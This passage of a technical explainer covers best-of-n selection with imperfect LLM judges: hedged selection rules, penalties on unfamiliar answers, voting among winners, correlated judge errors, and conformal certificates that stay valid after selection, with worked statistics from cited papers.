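| Plain best-of-n | 9 or 10 candidates | 0.814 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 10.5 candidates on average | 0.807 |
| Soft best-of-n, very many candidates | λ = 10.5 | 0.806 |
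| Linear rule, very many candidates | Cutoff at the 76th percentile | 0.839 |

Neither hedge beats plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Soft best-of-n helps when n is too large, since plain best-of-n falls to 0.08 with 256 candidates. This fits Gui and colleagues' finding that, with real judges, an audited cap on n and a softened rule gained about the same. The linear rule does a little better here because it never picks anything below its cutoff, but finding the right cutoff requires labels, as does finding the right n.

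On GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the linear rule's accuracy did not fall. The guarantee only sets a level below which performance won't drop, so a system that starts above that level can still get worse with more samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes the rule as overly conservative in practice and notes that it seldom beat best-of-n with a well-tuned n.

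The right amount of caution may also differ from prompt to prompt. Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, a rule that moves between the exponential and linear weightings depending on how many of a prompt's candidates score near the maximum. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 10% of candidates fall within 0.1 of the maximum. The rule moves towards the cautious linear weighting when 46% do, and towards plain best-of-n when only 0.1% do. Hsu and colleagues report that it outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences across a range of models and judges.

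Measuring the bunching takes no labels, but you can't tell from the scores alone whether the top candidates are any good. The label-free measure that Gui and colleagues tried, the spread of the top scores, did worse than guessing. They couldn't compare their cap directly with Best-of-Tails because the public data they used lacked the information required for that rule.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

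The linear rule treats every departure from the model's usual outputs as equally suspect. Yu and colleagues instead penalize each candidate according to how unfamiliar it looks. They assume a judge is reliable on typical answers but not on strange ones.

To measure unfamiliarity, they take the judge's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers from one of its middle layers. They train a small second network to predict those numbers on ordinary answers sampled from the model. Its predictions are good on answers like the ones it has seen and poor on others, so the system selects the candidate with the highest

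score − λ × (squared prediction error).

Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels. At selection time, computing the penalty takes about as much computation as computing the judge's score. A predictor that was too good worked less well, apparently because it could also reconstruct unfamiliar answers.

Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 candidates per question and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any number of candidates n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

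| Test | Judge alone | Penalty alone | Judge and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and also improved the peak. On the two harder tests, however, the system did best when it ignored the judge's score and picked the most familiar answer. Those results are evidence that the judge was poor, and they are little help in predicting how the penalty would work with a good one.

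Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the top-scored of 1,000 answers was wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. A simple format check might have caught some of the same failures. A penalty on unusual answers doesn't help when the judge overrates ordinary-looking ones through random error, and it could reject an unusual answer that is better than the rest.

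### Voting among winners

Best-of-n can return different answers when it is run repeatedly on the same question. On one mathematics question, a model was right about 30% of the time with a single sample, and best-of-n was right less than 80% of the time even at large n. The right answer can still be the most common result across runs. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, Majority-of-the-Bests, that is designed to return this most common result instead of the result of a single run.

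Repeating best-of-n with fresh samples would be expensive, so the rule reuses one batch of N outputs:

1. Draw a small subset of m outputs from the batch at random, allowing repeats.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scored output in the subset.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and return the answer that comes up most often.

The subsets have to be smaller than the batch. If m equals N, the top-scored output appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins every one of them, so the vote always gives the same answer as plain best-of-n. With N = 64 and m = 8, the top output wins only 12% of the subsets, the second 11% and the third 9%. If the second and third outputs both give the same different answer, they outvote the first. One overrated output therefore can't decide the result unless other high-scoring outputs give the same answer.

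This rule requires final answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two essays almost never match. If every output counts as a different answer, the top-scored one wins the most subsets, and the rule picks the same output as plain best-of-n.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their rule on five benchmarks with three answering models and two reward models, and it beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The rule needs no labels, no extra samples and, unlike pairwise judging, no extra calls to the judge. The resampling takes little compute and runs on an ordinary processor. The rule fails when a wrong answer is the most common result of best-of-n, for instance because many outputs contain the same mistake and the judge overrates them all. In that case, voting makes the rule more likely than best-of-n to choose the wrong answer.

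### Averaging several judges

A developer can also average the scores of several judges, which reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. If J judges each have error variance v, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

v × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

If J judges' errors each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is v(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. With independent errors, this is v/J and shrinks towards zero as the developer adds judges, but with positively correlated errors it never falls below ρv. The J judges are therefore equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can't exceed 1/ρ however many judges the developer adds.

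Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for judges that pick the better of two answers. Their main group had ten judges, made by giving each of five open-weight models two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. By the formula, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and any number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five.

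Errors were more correlated among more capable models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

These correlations concern right and wrong verdicts, but best-of-n depends on errors in scores. If score errors were correlated to the same degree, the normal model with both variances set to 1 would give the following results for the best of 16 candidates.

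| Judges | Winner's mean quality | Mean overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Ten, independent errors | 1.68 | 0.17 |
| Ten, correlation 0.21 | 1.56 | 0.45 |
| Ten, correlation 0.56 | 1.39 | 0.84 |

Averaging still helps in every row, but at a correlation of 0.56, ten times as much judging removes only a third of the overstatement.

Some of the frontier judges' shared errors could be mistakes in the labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 4% of pairs. Each judge would then appear to be wrong on about 8% of pairs, and the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46 because they would all contradict the same bad labels. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation for their ten open-weight judges. But those judges make so many errors of their own that bad labels affect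 the correlation much less, so this test doesn't show whether bad labels explain the frontier judges' shared errors.

More varied judges don't always make better choices either. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same 400 pairs, a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the group of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number measures how much the votes repeat each other, so a group of weak judges can score well on it.

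Weighting the judges can account for both their accuracy and their overlap. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fitted weights for four small language models on 200 labelled GSM8K questions, using the probability each model assigned to an answer as its score. Choosing by the weighted total mostly beat choosing by a plain sum. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the candidates, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, by far the strongest of the four, and almost none to Gemma's own score. When Phi wrote the candidates, every method gained only slightly.

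The weights can be negative, so a judge that is reliably wrong is still useful because its verdicts count in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of correlation between judges to future work, but weights fitted jointly should already give less credit to a judge that only repeats another. The weights have to be refitted on new labels whenever the judges or the task change enough to alter the judges' errors.

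### Rescoring the winner with a second judge

A second judge can also check the winner instead of helping to choose it. As noted earlier, the second score is unbiased if the second judge's errors average zero and are independent of the first judge's. If instead the two judges' errors, e₁ and e₂, have equal variance and correlation ρ, the normal model gives

E(e₂ | e₁) = ρ × e₁.

The second judge's average overstatement is therefore ρ times the first's. At a correlation of 0.56, the second judge overstates the best of 16 by 0.70, compared with 1.25 for the first.

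The two scores then differ by 0.55 on average. A developer who took the second score as the truth would think the first judge overstated quality by 0.55, when the real amount is 1.25. Dividing the difference by 1 − ρ gives the correct figure, but estimating ρ requires reference labels. Those labels should cover several candidates per prompt, since only errors that differ between candidates matter.

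The same problem arises with verdicts. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. A second approval therefore gives little protection against answers that the first judge should have rejected. Using independent judges doesn't help if the second judge also chooses among the finalists, because selection then favours its errors too.

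## Certificates that hold for selected outputs

A certificate computed on random outputs can fail on winners because selection breaks the assumption behind it. A simple remedy for best-of-n is to compute the certificate from labels on winners. Those labels cost money, and the certificate no longer applies when the system changes.

### Exchangeability

Examples are exchangeable if shuffling them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes exchangeability as the fundamental property behind conformal prediction, a family of methods that put guaranteed error margins around any model's predictions.

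Suppose a developer has 99 random outputs, each from a different prompt, with human quality ratings on the same scale as the judge's scores. For each output, the developer subtracts the rating from the score to get the judge's overstatement. A 100th output has a score but no rating. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new output's overstatement is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known values. Subtracting that value from the new score gives a lower limit on quality that holds at least 90% of the time, however bad the judge is.

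The step about ranks no longer holds after selection. If the new output was chosen as the best of 16, a large overstatement probably helped it win, so its overstatement is more likely to rank high than low. In the normal model with both variances at 1, 90% of random outputs have an overstatement of at most 1.28, but only about 52% of best-of-16 winners do. The developer's 90% limit would fail on nearly half the outputs the system uses.

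### Coverage on average and coverage after selection

A prediction set C contains the values that a method treats as plausible for an unknown outcome Y. In the example, it contains every quality above the limit. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage,

P( Y is in C ) ≥ 1 − α,

which is an average over all cases. A developer who acts only on selected cases needs selection-conditional coverage:

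P( Y is in C | the case was selected ) ≥ 1 − α.

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example from drug discovery. A model predicted which molecules were active against HIV, and chemists would naturally follow up the ones whose prediction set contained only "active". At a nominal error rate of 1%, more than 30% of these sets were wrong.

The example comes from *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022), which also reports results for a nominal error rate of 10%. At that rate, about 80% of the "active" sets were wrong, although the error rate over all molecules was close to the nominal 10%. Only 3% of the molecules were active, and about nine sets in ten listed both "active" and "inactive". A set that lists both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors fell in the remaining tenth, the only sets anyone would act on.

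### Calibrating on cases that could have been selected

Jin and Ren restore the guarantee by discarding calibration cases that the system would not have selected. For each selected case, their method works as follows:

1. Swap the selected case with one of the calibration cases.
2. Run the selection rule again on the swapped data.
3. Keep the calibration case if the rule now selects it in the other's place.
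4. Repeat for every calibration case, and compute the prediction set from those kept.

Jin and Ren call the kept cases the reference set. Any of them would have been selected in the same position, so selection doesn't reveal which one is the new case. The new case is therefore equally likely to have any rank within the reference set. They prove that the resulting prediction sets have selection-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α, provided that the order of the calibration cases doesn't affect the selection rule. A small reference set still gives a valid result, but the prediction sets may be too wide to be useful.

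When a system selects the K highest-scoring cases, the reference set from the swapping test consists of the calibration cases that score above the best unselected case. For best-of-n, those would be the labelled outputs that score higher than the runner-up. With 64 candidates, a random output does so about 2 times in 65, so 1,000 labelled outputs would leave a reference set of about 31.

This is hard to use directly because the labelled calibration outputs must be exchangeable with the candidates, which all answer one prompt. An answer to an easy prompt might outscore the runner-up on a hard prompt, but that would not be evidence about the hard prompt's winner. The calibration outputs would have to answer the same prompt as the candidates, and labelling 1,000 answers to a prompt in order to pick one is impractical.

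Selection can also make ordinary guarantees too cautious. Jin and Ren tested two measures of how unusual an outcome is on the HIV data. With one measure, ordinary prediction sets missed too often for the molecules with the lowest predicted activity and less often than promised for those with the highest. With the other measure, the pattern reversed. Their method had valid coverage in every case. Selection can likewise raise or lower agreement rates, so the developer needs labels on selected cases to find out which.

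### Labelling the winners

The developer can avoid this obstacle by treating a whole contest as one example. The developer first freezes the generator (the model, its instructions and its sampling settings), the judge, the number of candidates n, and any threshold the winner has to pass. The developer then draws fresh prompts from the traffic the system will receive, runs the complete pipeline on each, and has people label only the winners.

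*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that if a fixed procedure generates, scores and grades answers to exchangeable problems, the results are exchangeable too. The procedure selects answers the same way during calibration and in use, so selection doesn't make a new case different from the calibration cases.

The binomial bound from *Trust or Escalate* then applies to winners. If the judge and the reference label disagree on a share R of winners, the chance of finding no disagreements among 29 of them is (1 − R)^29, which is 4.7% at R = 10%. Finding no disagreements among 29 winners therefore bounds the disagreement rate below 10% with 95% confidence. With 28 winners, the bound would be just above 10%.

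| Disagreements found | Winners needed to bound the rate below 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |
| 9 | 154 |

The minimum sample is 29 winners, which is a poor choice for most pipelines. If the true disagreement rate is 5%, a sample of 29 has no disagreements only 23% of the time. At the same rate, a sample of 154 has nine or fewer disagreements 76% of the time.

These labels record whether each winner is acceptable. Certifying that the winner is the candidate people would have preferred requires labellers to read all the candidates. Li and colleagues offer a guarantee of human preference for judges choosing among 5 to 20 answers. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks an answer from the shortlist if that answer's lead over the others is large enough, and abstains otherwise.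 With both error rates set at 10%, the target is 81% agreement (0.9 × 0.9).

In one test on summaries, a single-stage version of the method should have met its target in 90% of data splits, but it did so in 82% with 5 candidates and 50% with 20. The two-stage version met the target in at least 91%. Li and colleagues attribute the single-stage shortfall to the weaker link between confidence and agreement in longer lists. That can't be the full explanation, because a poor confidence measure should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Their combined guarantee, however, does assume that higher confidence makes the shortlist less likely to miss the human favourite, an assumption they support with experiments but don't prove.

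### Why labels on random outputs are a poor substitute

Many developers already have labels on random outputs, and they can estimate the agreement rate on winners by taking a weighted average of those labels. When the judge picks the best of n outputs, an output at percentile u of its prompt's scores gets the weight n × u^(n−1), the density of the winner's percentile.

The trouble is that a few outputs near the top get nearly all the weight. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size,

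(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For m random outputs, the average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

∫₀¹ n² u^(2n−2) du = n² / (2n − 1).

The effective sample size is therefore about m² divided by m × n²/(2n − 1), which is

m(2n − 1) / n².

| Candidates (n) | Labelled winners that 1,000 random labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 4 | 438 |
| 16 | 121 |
| 64 | 31 |
| 256 | 8 |

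At n = 64, reweighting 1,000 random labels gives about the same precision as labelling 31 winners, which takes about 3% as many labels. Reweighting also requires each output's percentile within its own prompt, so the system has to generate and score more candidates anyway. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted data, so the developer would need a different bound or an approximation.

One advantage of random labels is that a developer can reweight the same set for any n. If a system draws only four candidates, an existing set may be good enough.

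### A certified threshold under best-of-n

In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tested what happens when a developer calibrates on unselected outputs and then selects. Two small Qwen models each wrote 32 solutions to school mathematics problems. The judges were simple predictors of whether a solution was correct, including one based on the model's word probabilities ("confidence") and one based on its internal activations (a "probe"). Balaji set a threshold using random solutions to half the problems, then applied it to best-of-n winners on the other half.

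In three of the four main combinations of model and predictor, the error rate among accepted winners rose past the target. The worst was the probe on Qwen3-4B, where the error rate rose from 0.87 times the target at n = 1 to 1.52 times at n = 32. The target was about 10%, so roughly 15% of accepted winners were wrong at n = 32. The exception was the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, where the error rate was 0.70 times the target before selection and 0.69 times after. This was also the only combination in which accuracy rose steadily with n.

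Balaji then calibrated on winners. This restored the guarantee at every n, but at n = 32 the system accepted at most 0.5% of winners in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, acceptance rose from 9% to 22% because selection had lowered the model's error rate to 12%, below the 16% target. The calibration sets had only 74 and 122 problems. With so few labels, a system with a mediocre judge will usually have to abstain to keep the guarantee valid.

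The uncorrected thresholds looked safe by the usual measure, since the error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of data splits, within the permitted 10%. This figure was low because the method accepted nothing in most splits and so made no errors there. For the four main combinations, it issued a threshold in only 3% to 14% of splits. Balaji proves that if a method fails with probability at most δ and issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P. When P is no larger than δ, every issued certificate could be wrong. In one simulation with no distribution shift, the method issued certificates in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those were wrong, though usually by a small margin.

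Labelled winners don't remove this problem. If a developer tests 20 pipelines on 29 winners each, and all 20 have a true disagreement rate of 10%, about one will probably pass. Picking that one repeats the winner's curse, because the developer is now selecting on certificates instead of scores.

### Certifying a complete pipeline

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, certify a frozen pipeline that includes a selection step. For each of 378 problems from MATH-500, a model wrote 32 solutions, and the system grouped them by final answer. A second model translated the four most common answers into formal statements, and the system tried to prove each one in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It then picked the proved answer that appeared in the most solutions.

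A proof alone was weak evidence that a pick was right. When fewer than a quarter of the solutions had a proved answer, the pick was right only 20% of the time, compared with 96% when at least three quarters had one. The system therefore accepted a pick only if it passed three thresholds, for how many solutions the formal statements covered, how many the proofs covered, and how far the pick led its strongest unproved rival.

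Bourigault and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among 125 combinations of thresholds. The target was an error rate below 15% with 95% confidence, using 151 calibration problems. The first method tests every combination on the calibration problems with a Bonferroni correction, which leaves each test a failure probability of 0.04%. To pass, a combination must then accept at least 49 answers, even if all of them are correct. The second method chooses one combination on 76 separate problems and tests only that one on the calibration problems, where 19 accepted answers are enough if all are correct.

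| Model translating answers into Lean | Problems with a proved answer | Splits certified, testing all combinations | Splits certified, choosing on separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 79% | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 64% | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The zero in the first row was almost inevitable, because proofs on 28% of 151 problems give about 42 answers, fewer than the 49 required. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the system accepted about 48% of the problems and was right on 98% of those.

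Bourigault and colleagues note that the most common answer, with no proof, was already right 91% of the time. With about 14 errors in 151 problems, it would pass a single test at the 15% target without abstaining on any problem. The proofs are more useful for a stricter target. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and the thresholds chosen separately, the median upper bound on the error rate was 6.2%, which is too low to be a valid bound for a method with a 9% error rate.

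The certificate applies to final answers, and a correct answer can have an irrelevant proof. In a hand check of 45 formal statements from the first translator, many were true but left out the original problem. Bourigault and colleagues estimate that only about 43% of that translator's proved statements were faithful translations. The 20 splits also reuse one set of generated solutions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models ran again.

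### Thresholds tuned on the calibration labels

Choosing thresholds on separate problems avoids an error that is easy to make. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) gives an exact example of this error in a published method. "Selection" in the title means accepting an answer because the model's uncertainty is low enough, rather than choosing the best of several candidates.

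The published method keeps a running total as it loosens the threshold. Each correct answer it accepts subtracts α from the total, and each wrong answer adds 1 − α. It then uses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. The total can rise and fall many times, so the method may choose a threshold where the total dipped only by luck. Wang and colleagues constructed a distribution for which, with 25 calibration examples and a 20% target, the true error rate among accepted answers is 20.8%. The excess is small, but the calculation is exact, so it disproves the general guarantee.

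Their correction first certifies a safe threshold on separate labels. The method may then loosen the threshold on the calibration labels, but only by a limited number of examples. If the safe threshold has a certified margin of η and there are N − 1 calibration examples, the limit is roughly

N × η / (1 − α),

where η is large only if the safe threshold accepts many answers and has an error rate well below α. On a set of common-sense questions, with a 20% target, one model answered 77.5% of questions instead of the 67.3% that the safe threshold allowed. Its error rate was 7.8%, so the method was still very cautious. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, a smaller model answered only 0.4%.

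The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so it doesn't give 95% confidence in the particular threshold a developer gets. Learn-then-Test, an older approach that includes the fixed-sequence testing Jung and colleagues used, is designed to provide that confidence. It also answered more questions than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. A developer would usually do better to test a preset list of thresholds than to adopt the correction, though the counterexample is a good reason to check how any existing tool chooses its threshold.

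### What voids a certificate

A certificate for winners applies to only one pipeline and one mix of prompts. The rule in *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on using language models to gate automatic actions, also works here. The rule is to freeze the complete scorer, calibrate on fresh examples, and recalibrate after any change to the model or its prompt.

Changing n is the easiest way to break the rule, because n looks like it only affects speed or cost. The earlier judge's top 1% of candidates are worthless. A certificate that fewer than 10% of its winners are worthless would be correct with 4 candidates but wrong with 64, where 47% of winners are worthless. Reducing n can also invalidate a certificate, since a smaller batch is less likely to contain a good answer.

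A new judge or generator changes which outputs win, even if it is better on average. Unannounced updates by the company hosting the model have the same effect. A developer who trains the generator on its own winning outputs has a new generator after every round and needs new labels each time.

The mix of prompts matters as much. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on school mathematics to the same models' answers on other reasoning tests, without best-of-n. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task's error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. The accepted answers were barely better than the rest. Even if traffic doesn't change, a certificate over all prompts doesn't cover the hard ones separately, which would take at least 29 winners from hard prompts.

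Reusing labels is harder to notice. If a developer uses the labelled winners to adjust the judge's instructions, choose n or set the threshold, those labels no longer provide a valid test of the result. Adding labels until the test passes has a similar effect. Suppose the true disagreement rate is 10%, and the developer checks after 29, 46 and 61 winners, stopping at the first pass. The chance of passing is about 9%, when it should be at most 5%.

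### What labelling winners costs

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how strict the target is. With no disagreements and 95% confidence, bounding the disagreement rate below 5% takes 59 winners, and bounding it below 1% takes 299. Letting the method also choose a threshold increases the number of labels needed. Balaji calculates that a 10% target at 90% confidence, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds, needs 51 accepted answers with no errors, or about 195 if 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Since the judge abstains on some winners, the developer has to label more than that in total.

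Each labelled winner also requires a full batch of candidates. At n = 64, getting 29 winners means generating and scoring 1,856 answers, though people read only the 29. One batch per prompt can be used for several values of n. The best of the first 16 candidates is also the best of all 64 a quarter of the time, in which case one label covers both. A developer who certifies several values of n and then uses whichever passes still has to correct for the number of tests.

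The labels have to be accurate, and winners may be harder to label than random outputs because their mistakes are the ones the judge missed. If the labellers also miss half of the bad winners, a clean sample of 29 only shows that the rate of bad winners they would catch is below 10%, so the true rate could be almost 20%.
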